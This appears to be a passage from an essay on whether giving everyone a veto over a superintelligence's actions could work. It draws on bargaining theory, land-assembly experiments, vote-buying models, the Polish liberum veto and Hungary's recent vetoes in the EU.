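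Everyone reasons the same way, so the prices add up to *P* = *nQ*. Putting this into *Q* = 1 − *P* gives *Q* = 1/(*n* + 1), and each person also charges 1/(*n* + 1). If consent were free, all projects would go ahead, with an average value of 1/2. At the total price *P*, a share *Q* goes ahead, with an average value of (1 + *P*)/2. People therefore realise a share *Q*(1 + *P*) of the possible surplus, which equals (2*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1)².

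| People whose consent is needed | Price each one asks | Projects that go ahead | Their joint income per project | Possible surplus realised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 33% | 0.22 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 9% | 0.08 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 | 2% |

Each person in the last row makes a modest demand, about a hundredth of what the best project is worth, but together these demands stop 99 projects out of 100. The hundred people would earn 25 times as much if they agreed to charge 0.50 in total. With eight billion people, the realised surplus falls to about one part in four billion.

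Buchanan and Yoon measure waste somewhat differently, by the income that the owners lose. Their parking lot gets less useful as it fills up, so the best outcome is the one a single owner would choose. Ten owners together earn about a third of what a single owner would, and a hundred earn 4%. In the model of *Fragmentation in Property*, underuse grows with both the number of fragments and the value lost by keeping them apart. A developer with only five plots on a block may still be able to put up a smaller building, but if 100 parties must all consent, 99 consents are worth nothing.

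Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that agreements among the holders would solve the problem, but they assume that such agreements are impracticable. They also note that the number of people who can exclude others is usually small, which would not be true if everyone alive had a veto.

### When nobody can tell who loses

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows what everyone else stands to gain. Usually people know only their own gains, which makes consent harder to get even if nobody demands payment for it. Suppose a project costs money, everyone pays the same share, and each person independently finds it worth the price with probability 0.99. The probability that all n people accept is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.37 for 100 people and about 0.00004 for 1,000. For eight billion people to have an even chance of agreeing, each person's chance of refusing would have to be less than one in eleven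 billion.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) prove in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that agreement fails in large groups even if the designer charges less to people who value the project less and compensates those it harms. In their model, everyone must agree on a yes-or-no decision, and each person alone knows how much she would gain or lose. As the number of people grows, the probability that they carry out a worthwhile project tends to zero, even if everybody knows that it is worthwhile overall. This contradicts a common reading of the Coase theorem, that people who can bargain freely will always reach the efficient outcome.

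Suppose, for example, that each of *n* people gains 1 from a project with probability 3/4 and loses 1 with probability 1/4. The average gain is 0.5 per person, so in a large group the project is almost certainly worth doing. Let *H* be the chance that it goes ahead if a given person reports a gain, and *L* the chance if she reports a loss.

A person who really loses will consent only if she expects at least *L* in compensation. There are three gainers for every loser, so each gainer has to pay at least *L*/3 on average, and an honest gainer expects at most *H* − *L*/3. A gainer who poses as a loser pays nothing, collects the compensation and still benefits from the project, so he expects at least 2*L*. He will be honest only if *H* − *L*/3 is at least 2*L*, so *L* can be at most three-sevenths of *H*. A single claim of loss must therefore cut the project's chances by more than half.

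One person out of many can't have that much influence. Her report matters only if the others' reports leave the decision close enough for hers to change it, and the chance of that is at most about 0.92/√*n*. Both requirements can hold only if the project's overall chance of going ahead is below about 1.4/√*n*, which is 14% for 100 people, 0.14% for a million and about 0.0015% for eight billion.

The proof needs several conditions:

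- Each person's gain or loss is private and independent of everyone else's.
- Nobody has to accept a deal that she expects to leave her worse off than the default.
- The payments come from within the group. An outsider could buy everyone's consent by paying each person 1, but that would cost twice as much as the project's surplus.
- Some people might really lose. If everyone were sure to gain, nobody would need compensation.
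- Nobody can escape the project's effects, so the others can't go ahead without the objector.

A superintelligence might change some of these. It could deliver a benefit only to the people who accept it, as in the default of proceeding without Ben. It might also produce enough wealth to pay everyone, but people could then claim a share of that wealth, and the bargaining would start again.

The size of the gains also matters, because the theorem describes what happens as the number of people grows without limit. If each gainer in the example gained *G* instead of 1, the ceiling would rise in proportion to *G* + 1. For eight billion people, it would reach 100% once each gainer gained about 130,000 times what a loser would lose. A cure for a fatal disease might pass that mark if the losers only had to put up with factory noise. The guarantee of failure is therefore weakest for the most valuable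 things a superintelligence could offer, unless somebody would lose something equally valuable.

The independence condition looks least realistic, because neighbours often feel the same way about a dam or a factory. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, relax it by letting each person's feelings resemble those of the people around her, so long as those feelings reveal almost nothing about the population as a whole. They also assume that the procedure treats people anonymously and works in a similar way for all large groups. In the limit, as the group grows, neither the decision nor the payments depend on what anyone feels. Compensation then can't be directed to the people who deserve it, so the group must either change nothing or impose losses on some of its members. In a worked example, they find a ceiling that falls with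 the square root of the group's size, as it does above.

Lehrer and Neeman think this helps to explain why useful reforms take so long. Their most striking example is American oil, where it was generally agreed that separate owners above a single field do better if they run it as one unit. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were not fully under joint management. The owners were numerous and unsure what their shares were worth, as the theory requires, but we can't tell from the figures whether this or plain holding out caused the delay.

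*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) reaches a similar result for a designer choosing a rule for funding a public good that must hold up under uncertainty about what people want. If any fixed share of people value the good highly, even 99%, the chance that the rule provides it still goes to zero as the group grows, although providing it would be efficient.

Other theorists have shown that this problem can be avoided if people's valuations are even slightly correlated. A designer can then offer each person bets on what the others will report, chosen so that only an honest person would want to accept them. This makes almost any decision rule possible. Lehrer and Neeman object that the designer would need to know what each person believes about every other person, which is infeasible in a large group. A superintelligence might be able to learn this, but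 it would probably then know people's preferences as well.

All these results take the proposal as given, but a veto also affects what gets proposed. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2007) finds that when someone with his own interests writes the proposal, a unanimity rule often leaves voters better off, and sometimes the proposer too. Earlier research had concluded that unanimity is uniquely bad because it wastes the information voters hold, but the paper finds that this conclusion depends on treating the proposal as fixed. In the community of 100, a proposer who needs 51 votes can ignore Ana's loss of 20, while one who needs all 100 has to compensate her. Voters benefit from this only if the group is small enough, or the gains large enough, for some proposal to pass.

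### If the machine knows every reservation price

The Mailath–Postlewaite theorem depends on private information, which a superintelligence might remove. Lehrer and Neeman point out that when everyone's gains and losses are common knowledge, finding payments that benefit everybody is not difficult, provided such payments exist. A machine that could read reservation prices would know what Ana loses and what the others gain. No gainer could pose as a loser, and the machine could set each person's charge below what the project is worth to her instead of charging everyone the same.

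That solves only one of the two difficulties. Lehrer and Neeman treat the veto as a right to block whatever would leave a person worse off, and they deliberately exclude anyone who turns down a gain in the hope of a bigger one. Ana does this when she asks for 500. The machine knows she would settle for a little over 20, but that doesn't help, because her veto works whether or not anyone believes her.

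Suppose each of the 100 people, with full information, names the gain she insists on, and the action goes ahead only if the total is no more than the surplus of 970. Any set of demands that adds up to exactly 970 is stable, because anyone who asked for more would block the deal and anyone who asked for less would get less. Deadlock can also be stable. If everyone insists on 20, nobody can save the deal by lowering her own demand, because the other 99 demands already add up to more than the surplus. So a machine that knows the prices can tell that a good agreement exists, but neither it nor anyone else can tell from the prices which one people will accept.

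One remedy is to fix the division in advance. A developer who promises never to improve her offer may well give in when only one plot is missing, but a superintelligence that reliably follows its rule won't. Suppose it offers the equal split of Nash's solution and never reopens a rejected proposal. Ana is offered 29.7 and would get nothing if she vetoed. Ben is offered the same gain as everyone else, and threatening a veto can't get him more. Everyone then accepts, provided that people care only about what they receive and the superintelligence has measured their losses correctly.

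This is a large improvement, though it depends on what the machine does after a veto. If it proposes the second-best action, people will block good proposals to reach ones they like better. Suppose a factory could stand in the east or the west of a town, and money doesn't make up for the noise. People in the east will veto the eastern site and wait for the western one, and people in the west will do the reverse. A fixed division of money doesn't settle this, so the rule must also fix which action the machine proposes and how often it may try.

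People may also disagree about the division rule. If the rule only compensated Ana for her loss and split the rest among the other 99, they would each gain about 9.8 instead of 9.7, and Ana would gain nothing. Equal gains look even less attractive under the deadly default, where they leave an immune Ben far ahead of everyone else. If the choice of rule needs unanimous consent, people will argue over the rule instead of the 970 units, with the same stakes and the same vetoes. If the designer imposes a rule, the designer's authority settles the dispute. Nobody ends up worse off than under the default, but people have not unanimously agreed to the terms.

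A sense of fairness can undo even an imposed rule, because it makes a person's reservation price depend on what others get. Ana might accept a gain of 1 if everyone gained 1, but refuse it if her neighbours gained 9.8. A machine that knew this about her could take it into account, but there might be no division that everyone would accept. If each of the 100 people thinks she deserves a gain of at least 10 and would rather have nothing than accept less, they need 1,000 in total. There is only 970 to share, so even a machine with perfect knowledge of their preferences could not find a division they would all accept.

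The division rule also has to specify what counts as a loss. If Ana really became more attached to her land, so that her loss rose to 40, the surplus would fall to 950 and her gain to 9.5, so she would gain nothing by cultivating the attachment. But suppose she gives an assistant a binding instruction to veto unless she gets 500. If the machine goes by what she would accept, it must give her 500 before dividing the remaining 490, which gives everyone another 4.9. If it goes by her actual loss, it offers her 29.7 and the assistant vetoes. If Ben and one more person give the same instruction, the three demand 1,500, which is more than the action is worth to everyone else, so it fails under either measure.

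## How common holdouts are in experiments and land assembly

In land assembly experiments, volunteers play the buyer and the owners, and the money they take home depends on the deals they make. The experimenters set what each plot is worth to its owner, so unlike a real buyer, they know whether an owner refused an offer because it was too low or because he hoped for more. The groups are tiny compared with billions of veto-holders, but these experiments are the most direct evidence on how often people hold out.

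### Two owners and a stingy buyer

Winn and McCarter (2016), in *Who's Holding Out?*, had one buyer bargain with two landowners. A computer drew each owner's value for his plot between 50 and 100 points, and the buyer's value for the pair between 100 and 250. Everyone knew the ranges, but each person knew only his own value. A single plot was worth nothing to the buyer. He could make offers for five rounds, and the owners could only accept or refuse. He paid nothing unless both accepted. Each round without a deal reduced everyone's earnings by 5%, including what the owners earned by keeping their land.

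In 32 of the 45 negotiations, the land was worth more to the buyer than to the owners. Buyers completed 23 of these deals, so 28% failed. Participants lost 18.1% of the points they could have earned, mostly through delay. That percentage understates how badly they did, because owners who never sold still earned the value of their land. With two plots worth 75 points each on average, participants would have earned about 6,750 points over the 45 negotiations if no buyer had ever made an offer. They earned 6,756.

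The owners caused less of this than the theory of holdouts suggests. In 22.6% of cases an owner turned down an offer above his own value, and the offers he turned down exceeded it by 8.4 points on average. In four of the nine failed deals, neither owner had held out. Buyers were more often at fault. A buyer who could make only one offer, of *β* for each plot, would keep *V* − 2*β* if both owners accepted, where *V* is his value for the pair. Both would accept with probability ((*β* − 50)/50)², so his best offer would be (*V* + 50)/3, which is 75 for an average buyer. The buyers opened at 58.6 on average, and 60% of their final offers were still below this benchmark.

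A superintelligence acting for everyone has no reason to keep the surplus for itself, so it wouldn't make stingy offers. If the buyers had offered enough in those four cases, they would have completed 84% of the worthwhile deals instead of 72%.

Winn and McCarter also ran 45 negotiations in which the buyer could force an owner to sell. The two sides then spent money to influence the price, and the side that spent more was more likely to get the price it wanted. Owners refused profitable offers in only 4.3% of cases, but spending on the price contests used up the savings from faster deals, and participants lost 18.6% of the available points.

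In another 45 negotiations, the buyer couldn't force a sale but could buy a different plot, worth 20% less to him, from a third owner. Owners of the original plots held out in 6.7% of cases, not significantly different from the rate under forced sales, and the loss fell to 11.5%. The less valuable plot was enough to discourage most holdouts, but it worked because it belonged to somebody else. If everyone had a veto, they could block the machine's alternatives too.

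### Four owners who can talk to each other

The experiment in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) had four owners, who could send each other messages. This buyer took more risk because he had to pay every owner who signed, even if another refused. He could resell the plots he bought, but only at a basic price. Each round of delay cost him 5% of his earnings and cost the owners nothing.

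Half of the 24 worthwhile deals failed, and participants captured 41.1% of the possible gains. Of the owners, 48.3% refused an offer that would have left them better off. No plot was worth more than 150,000 to its owner in the laboratory's currency, and owners who kept their plots paid a tax of 10,000, so any owner gained by accepting more than 140,000. Owners still rejected 65.5% of such offers. Those who held out had turned down about 53,700 more than their plots were worth to them, or only about $3.25 in real money.

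The buyers lost money in 63% of the negotiations and abandoned a quarter of the worthwhile deals early. A superintelligence could keep making offers for longer, but this would not help much against owners who, like an immune Ben, lose nothing by waiting.

Larger gains made agreement more likely. Buyers completed two-thirds of the twelve most valuable deals and only one-third of the other twelve. But a third of the most valuable deals failed even though each would have created a gain of at least 358,000 on land worth about 500,000 to its owners.

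DeSantis and colleagues also tested two taxes that might discourage holdouts. One taxed an owner on the highest offer he had refused. About as many owners held out as before, but for half as much, and the share of worthwhile deals that failed fell to 21%. Under the other tax, each owner had to name a price at which he would sell, and the tax rose with the price. A computer bought the land whenever the four prices added up to less than what the land was worth to the buyer. Although 94.2% of owners named a price above what their plots were worth to them, 83% of the worthwhile deals went through, and participants captured 92.3% of the possible gains.

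Exaggeration did little harm because the deals had enough surplus to cover it. The average owner asked for about 42,000 too much, excluding one group in which every owner asked for a million or more. Four such owners would take 168,000 from a surplus that averaged 379,000. Ten would ask for 420,000 too much, which is more than that surplus, so the average deal would fail.

This is less worrying if the gains grow with the number of people. A shopping mall is worth no more when its site has a hundred owners instead of four, but a cure is worth more when it saves more people. The group that asked for millions is harder to dismiss because, although it was only one group in thirty, a worldwide veto would give the same power to many millions of people like its members.

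### Why most deals get done

In experiments, most deals with several parties go through. Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, ran six versions of a bargaining game and found that holding out was common and, on average, profitable. Yet when people had several rounds to bargain, nearly all of them eventually reached a deal. DeSantis and colleagues list ten earlier laboratory studies with failure rates that averaged 9.8% and ranged from 0 to 59.4%.

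The earlier experiments gave people strong reasons to settle, because in nearly all of those that Winn and McCarter reviewed, owners earned nothing by keeping their plots. Someone whose veto would leave them to die of the disease along with everyone else has a similar reason to settle. Negotiations failed more often when owners had land worth keeping, as in the experiments with two and four owners, although those experiments differed from the earlier ones in other ways.

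Some of the successes also involved no veto. *The holdout problem and urban sprawl* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2011) included a version in which the buyer needed only two of three owners. Parente and Winn (2012) did the same, with a computer making each owner a single offer. In both cases, an owner who asked for too much could lose the sale to a neighbour.

| Experiment | Owners who must agree | Can one owner block the deal? | Worthwhile deals that failed |
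| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winn and McCarter, no alternative plot | both of 2 | yes | 28% |
| Winn and McCarter, inferior plot also for sale | both of 2, or the other plot's owner | no | under 7% |
| DeSantis and colleagues, no special tax | all 4 | yes | 50% |
| DeSantis and colleagues, tax on refused offers | all 4 | yes | 21% |
| Cadigan and colleagues, one plot to spare | any 2 of 3 | no | 0 of 64 |
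| Parente and Winn, one plot to spare | any 2 of 3 | no | 6 of 768 |

The deals in the table rarely fail unless one owner can block them. We therefore can't rely on the most encouraging results when judging a rule that gives everyone a veto.

A completed deal may also be a bad one. In Winn and McCarter's basic design, about a third of negotiations ended in a sale even when the land was worth more to the owners than to the buyer. Some owners accepted less than the land was worth to them, probably because each further round of talks cost them money. Under a worldwide veto, a person who can't afford to wait might similarly consent to a loss, and anyone counting vetoes would take her silence for approval.

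### Offers that depend on everyone else

Agreement depends on the type of contract as well as the people. In *Holdout*, Collins and Isaac (2012) found that holdouts could reliably destroy a large part of the possible gains, and that contracts that bind only if everyone signs made agreement easier. DeSantis and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Carl Kitchens and Alex Roomets in which everyone knew everyone else's values and a buyer approached four owners in turn. Any owner could walk away and cancel all the contracts. The gains under these conditional contracts differed by only 1.5% from those in a version where the buyer could pay a fee to force a sale. This is some of the best evidence for a veto system run by a machine that knows what everyone wants, though there were only four owners and they could lose only a few dollars.

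In *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem*, Swope, Wielgus and colleagues (2011) also reported some results that contradict the usual view that the last owner to bargain has the advantage. They still thought that overcoming holdouts completely might require subsidies or compulsory purchase.

A more recent idea is to pay a bonus to people who accept a deal that then fails. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas in which a sale went ahead only if enough owners accepted. Owners who refused could earn more than those who sold, so each had a reason to let others sell. If everyone expects a sale to fail, nobody gains by accepting, so it fails. The bonus prevents this by rewarding owners who accept when too few others do. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of owners who agreed to sell by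 35% and nearly doubled how often enough of them agreed.

Under a unanimity rule, a single objector would trigger the bonus for everyone else. At a dollar a person, each failed proposal would cost about $8 billion. A group of friends could also agree that one of them will veto and that they will all split the others' bonuses.

Fixing the terms in advance may not persuade people either. In an experiment by Zhang, pairs had to agree on contributions to a shared project without knowing how much the other person valued it. In one version, a lottery made one of them a "dictator". Contributions then matched people's valuations better, but the pairs agreed no more often, mainly because the lottery's loser was reluctant to contribute even when theory predicted they would. A machine that announces a fair division and never reopens it might meet the same reluctance.

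### From four people to eight billion

None of these experiments directly measured how a large population would behave, but we can extrapolate from them by assuming that each owner agrees with the same probability, independently of the others, whatever the group size. Pairs completed 72% of worthwhile deals and groups of four completed 50%, which implies that each owner agreed with a probability of about 0.85 in pairs and 0.84 in groups of four. At 0.85, ten people would all agree about 20% of the time, and a hundred about once in eleven million attempts. If we leave out the four failures that were purely the buyers' fault, the probability for pairs rises to about 0.92, but a hundred people would still all agree less than once in 4,000 attempts.

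The two figures are probably close only by luck, since the four owners faced different contracts and could talk to each other. It is also unrealistic to assume that people decide independently. A person who sees everyone else sign may give in, or may realise how much his own signature is worth. But the limited evidence on the number of owners points the same way, because Cadigan and colleagues found that more owners meant longer delays and more failures.

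Even if no group failed in the laboratory, we would learn little about a worldwide veto. With no failures in 64 groups, we could be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 4.6%. A worldwide veto can tolerate a refusal rate of only one in eleven billion, and an experiment would need more volunteers than there are people alive to detect refusals that rare.

### What developers pay in Los Angeles

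Outside the laboratory, economists don't know how much owners value their land, but they can see what developers pay. Brooks and Lutz (2016), in *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City*, studied land in Los Angeles that developers bought to combine with neighbouring plots. Without holdouts or other obstacles, this land should sell for no more than other land, since any premium would tempt more owners to sell to developers until it disappeared. Brooks and Lutz found a premium of 15 to 40%. An earlier draft, which followed each of the 2.2 million plots in Los Angeles County for eleven years, put it at 50 to 65%, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

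The premium is evidence that something obstructs these sales, but it doesn't measure how many deals fail. If one owner demands ten times the market price and the developer gives up, no sale is recorded. The premium also may not be entirely a reward for holding out. Many people value their homes above the market price, which is one reason they haven't already sold them, so a developer who pays them 30% extra may only be covering their real loss.

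Developers can also build around people who refuse to sell. The American Economic Association's summary of the study describes a woman who wouldn't sell her house. The developers changed their plans and built a shopping mall around it on three sides. Here, the default was to go ahead without the person who objected.

### Refusals that aren't about money

In laboratory experiments, the experimenter sets the value of each plot, so an owner who turns down 90 points for a plot worth 75 is holding out. Winn and McCarter also called the plots "inputs" so that people's feelings about land wouldn't affect their decisions. This is a sensible way to isolate strategy, but it removes sincere refusals. In a real sale, nobody can look up what a house is worth to its owner. A widow who turns down five times the market price for the house where she raised her children may be holding out, or no payment may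 be enough. A study of failed deals in a city would count her refusal as a failure either way, even though a veto is supposed to protect sincere refusals.

Participants in the experiment with four owners took home about $24 on average. Higher stakes could make holdouts less or more common. People might be less willing to gamble with a cure than with $3, but the cure would also be worth far more to the others, who would pay more for a holdout's consent.

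Winn and McCarter also made sure that nobody met the same person twice, so participants couldn't reward or punish each other for earlier decisions. Under a permanent veto, the same people could face each other repeatedly. Ben could build a reputation for never settling for little, and his neighbours could retaliate by refusing to consent to anything he wanted.

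## Sold vetoes and extortion, and how to resist them

If the same people deal with each other repeatedly under a permanent veto, they can trade the right to block. People who want an action may pay for consent, and people who want to stop it may pay for a veto. Some of these payments are fair, so a rule that treats all of them alike will either reward blackmail or leave people without fair compensation.

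### Compensation, ransom and bribery

Ana loses 20 if the action goes ahead, so she accepts 21 in compensation and consents. Ben gains 10 from the same action, but he takes 5 for dropping a threat to veto it. Now suppose that Victor, who lives outside the community, sells a product that the action would make worthless, so he pays Ben 11 to veto it.

Philosophers have tried to separate the first kind of payment from the second by asking what makes a proposal a threat. In Robert Nozick's 1969 account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, one person coerces another if he wants to stop her from doing something and tells her he will make doing it worse for her, and she believes him and holds back partly for that reason. Ben does this to the others when they pay him, because he wants to stop them from refusing, but Ana also vetoes if they refuse.

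Nozick therefore needs a baseline. A proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than in the normal or expected course of events, and an offer if it wouldn't. "Expected" can mean what people predict or what they are entitled to. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day promises to spare him today if he does some task. This is an offer relative to the beating the slave predicted, but a threat relative to what he is entitled to, which is not to be beaten at all. In such cases Nozick uses the baseline that the recipient prefers. That doesn't help with Ana and Ben, because the other 98 people would prefer a world in which neither of them blocked anything.

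Harry Frankfurt objected that a baseline of normal events is unstable. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout, calls Frankfurt's alternative the subtraction baseline. It compares the proposal with what would happen if the person making it were not involved. Without Ben, the others would have their benefit, so his demand is a threat. But Ana would not be blocking the benefit if she were not involved either, so this baseline does not distinguish her case from his.

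Alan Wertheimer's test, which the encyclopedia also describes, is whether the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights. If a universal veto gives Ben an unconditional right to block, he violates nobody's rights by using it, so his ransom demand counts as ordinary trade under this test. A designer could avoid this by giving people a right to block only what would harm them, but someone would then have to check whether Ben would be harmed.

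In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling drew a more useful distinction, between warnings and threats. A warning tells people what you would do anyway, while a threat commits you to something you would rather not do when the time comes. We can tell them apart by asking what each person would do if nobody could pay anyone.

| Payment | What the recipient would do without any payments | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
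| 21 to Ana for consenting | veto | the action goes ahead and she is no worse off |
| 5 to Ben for consenting | consent | the others lose 5 and more people may copy him |
| 11 to Ben for vetoing | consent | the community loses a surplus of 970 |

The same test applies when Ana holds out for 500. She would consent willingly for a little over 20. The rest, nearly 480, is a ransom because it depends on her threat to turn down a deal she would rather accept.

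### When Ben's threat is credible

If there is only one proposal and everyone knows that Ben gains 10 from it, they can ignore his threat. He does better if he can convince the others that he loses 20, as Ana does. They will then expect him to veto, and he never has to persuade them that he would hurt himself by vetoing.

Repetition can also make the threat believable. Schelling pointed out that a threat, unlike a promise, costs the person making it nothing when it works, so Ben can keep repeating a successful one. Suppose that the machine makes a similar proposal every year, Ben asks for 5 each time, and he values next year's income at 90% of this year's. Payments of 5 a year from next year on are worth 45 to him today. Vetoing once costs him 10, so it is worthwhile if he sees more than a 22% chance that it will make the others give in from then on.

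This reasoning fails if everyone knows which proposal will be the last. Ben would have no reason to veto that one, so vetoing the one before it would gain him nothing, and so on back to the first. But if the veto is permanent, there is no last proposal, and even with a fixed end the others might pay if they suspected Ben was simply stubborn.

The others can build a reputation too. Paying Ben forever would cost them the equivalent of 50 today, less than the 960 they lose if he blocks one proposal, so they should pay him if he is the only one demanding payment. Each person who copies him adds 50 to the bill. With 17 such people, paying them all costs the other 83 the equivalent of 850, while refusing and losing one proposal costs them 800. Refusing is then cheaper, provided that a single refusal ends the demands.

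### One seller is enough

Victor has a much easier task than the people who want the action, because they need all 100 people to consent and he needs only one veto. If they pay Ana 21, she comes out only 1 ahead, so Victor can buy her veto for 2 and destroy a surplus of 970. Vetoes are cheapest to buy from people whose compensation barely covers their losses.

The best protection is to spread the gains evenly, so that nobody's veto is cheap to buy. Everyone then gains 9.7, and Victor has to pay slightly more than that, which is still only 1% of what his veto destroys. However the gains are divided, he never has to pay more than about the average gain per person. With eight billion people, a blocker could block an action by paying about one eight-billionth of what it is worth to humanity.

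An outsider can even control a committee at no cost if she can reward decisive votes differently from others, as Dal Bó (2007) shows in *Bribing Voters*. An earlier version, Dal Bó (2004), gives the example of three neighbours who own a green space and decide its use by majority vote. Suppose each would lose 100 if a developer built on it. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus 100 if his vote is decisive. A neighbour whose vote isn't decisive gains a penny by voting yes, and one whose vote is decisive is fully compensated. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays three pennies for a decision that costs the neighbours 300 in total.

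A unanimity rule stops her, because every yes is then decisive and she has to pay all 300. This is a strong argument for vetoes, since under any weaker rule someone could buy a large group's consent to its own ruin for almost nothing. But Victor can use the same trick to block an action. Dal Bó notes that it also works on two voters when the briber needs only one vote, as a blocker always does under unanimity. Suppose Victor promises Ben and a neighbour a penny each for vetoing, plus 11 to either of them if his is the only veto. If the neighbour vetoes, the action is blocked anyway and Ben may as well take the penny. If the neighbour consents, Ben can veto, giving up a gain of 10 and receiving a little over 11. The neighbour faces the same choice, so both veto and Victor pays only two pennies.

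Victor has to see who vetoed, and the two have to believe his promise. They could also protect themselves with a contract that makes whoever vetoes pay the other 20. Dal Bó finds that talking without binding contracts doesn't help. He also considers letting any member switch a committee to unanimous voting, which rules out bribes for decisions that do more harm than good. But he concludes that when members want different things, this gives everyone a veto and leaves a real committee "quite ineffective".

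If everyone has a veto, Victor can block the action himself. He would need to buy a veto only if the rule limited his own, for instance by rationing vetoes or disregarding commercial objections. Every such limit gives some people a reason to buy other people's vetoes. Companies and governments are also potential buyers, because they have no personal veto under this rule and can afford to buy one.

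### The liberum veto

The best-known market in vetoes was in the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, whose parliament, the Sejm, required unanimous consent. In 1652 a deputy, Władysław Siciński, objected to extending the session beyond its legal term and left. The Sejm treated its laws as a single package, so his objection cancelled everything agreed in that session. Historians usually count this as the first use of the liberum veto, the right of one deputy to end a session, and many suspect Siciński acted for the magnate Janusz Radziwiłł.

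By a commonly cited count, the Sejm met about 150 times between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of those sessions passed no laws. A few failed before 1652, and others ran out of time without a formal veto, so the figure overstates the veto's direct effect. Even so, only one session passed any laws under Augustus III, who reigned for three decades until 1763.

Foreign governments paid for some of this. France, Austria, Prussia and Russia all spent money on deputies, and they needed only one willing man out of roughly two hundred. Russia and Prussia also agreed by treaty in 1720 to preserve the veto. In 1768, with Russian troops in the country, the Sejm confirmed it for important matters of state in a set of supposedly permanent laws.

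Polish nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league whose assembly decided by majority. The Sejm that abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791 met as a confederation, so no single deputy could block the reform. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 the neighbouring powers had divided the whole country among themselves.

Historians dispute whether the veto ruined the Commonwealth. The traditional argument is that a paralysed Sejm couldn't fund an army while neighbouring states built large ones. But deputies had worked by consensus for generations before 1652, usually by pressing a lone objector until he gave in, so something else must have changed. A common explanation is the rise of a few very rich families, who used poorer deputies to wreck each other's plans. If so, the man who called out the veto seldom acted alone, and the families might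 have found other ways to obstruct without it. Local assemblies also took over some taxation and administration when the Sejm failed. Devastating wars and a decline in grain exports came in the same period as the broken sessions, so economists find it hard to say how much of the country's poverty to blame on the veto.

Regardless of this dispute, a single objection destroyed a whole session's work, which made each veto far more valuable to a buyer. If a machine put forward its proposals separately, each objection would block only one.

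### Hungary and the European Union

Every member of the European Union must agree to each stage of admitting a new country, and Hungary has repeatedly used this veto against Ukraine. Viktor Orbán's government was openly hostile to Ukraine's membership. Péter Magyar succeeded him in May 2026 and sought better relations, but Hungary kept blocking Ukraine.

The negotiations cover six groups of subjects, called clusters. In June Hungary and Ukraine agreed on an 11-point plan to strengthen the rights of ethnic Hungarians in western Ukraine. According to Jarábik's *Friends on Ukraine's Terms?* (2026), Hungary secured recognition of its long-standing concerns before the first cluster opened that month. A second cluster opened in July, but a Hungarian veto delayed the process in September (Euronews, *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process*, 2026). Hungary wanted Ukraine's parliament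 to pass the promised laws first, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Ungaria deblochează negocierile Ucrainei în UE și ajută, indirect, și Republica Moldova*. Ukraine passed one on education in minority languages, and on 13 October the EU opened two more clusters.

This looks much like Ana's compensation. Hungary claimed that a group it cares about stood to lose something, asked for a remedy and consented once it had one. But Antena 3 also reported that member states expected to release, at the same meeting, €4.2 billion in development funds that the EU had withheld from Hungary because of corruption. Neither side described the money as payment for Hungary's consent, and each decision had its own justification. Still, an outsider can't easily rule out a trade when the money and the veto come up together.

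The next objection is harder to explain as compensation. Hungary blocked the last two clusters on 20 and 27 October, and Adevărul's *Ungaria blochează din nou negocierile de aderare ale Ucrainei la UE* noted that Hungary hadn't made its reasons public. Ireland, which was chairing the meetings, scheduled the second vote even though it knew Hungary hadn't changed its mind, and one diplomat thought this was meant to put pressure on Budapest. Ukraine's ambassador to the EU said that Hungary had only asked for more time to study the documents. But according to Világgazdaság's *Rendkívüli fordulat, Magyarország nem vétózza tovább Ukrajna uniós csatlakozását* (2026), EU diplomats said Magyar didn't want to look too soft on Ukraine to voters at home.

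Hungary dropped this objection in the third week of November. Mediafax's *Ungaria renunță la veto-ul împotriva Ucrainei* (2026) reported that ambassadors still had to confirm the decision. Diplomats expected all six clusters to be open by December, but any member can still block later stages. Moldova, whose application has moved alongside Ukraine's, also had to wait. In July Hungary offered to let Moldova go ahead separately, but the other members didn't support this.

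The dispute over money has moved to the EU's budget for 2028–2034, which also needs every government's agreement. On 24 November Magyar said Hungary would not support including funds for Ukraine. He cited the large deficit he inherited and his wish for Hungary to choose its own way of helping, according to UA.NEWS's *Magyar did not support funding for Ukraine in the EU budget*. Ukraine says it needs €115 billion for 2027 alone, of which the EU has so far approved €45 billion as a loan.

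The other governments have tried to get around vetoes with passerelle clauses, Article 7 and coffee breaks, the three methods listed in the title of Euronews' *Passerelles, 7. cikk, kávészünetek* (2026). Passerelle clauses let governments switch a subject to majority voting, but only if they all agree. Article 7 lets them suspend a member's voting rights, but only if all the others agree that it has seriously breached the EU's values. The coffee break dates from December 2023, when the other 26 leaders agreed to open talks with Ukraine while Orbán was out of the room, and it works only if the objector is willing to leave.

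### Banning the sale of consent

The simplest defence is to forbid payment, which removes Ben's reason to threaten. But a complete ban would also deny Ana her compensation, so the designer might ban only private deals and let the machine include compensation in its proposals.

A ban also has to cover more than cash. Hungary's open demand was for a law about schools, and Ben could ask for a job for his brother or a vote on some later proposal. A ban wide enough to cover such demands would also prevent much of the ordinary bargaining people use to reach agreements.

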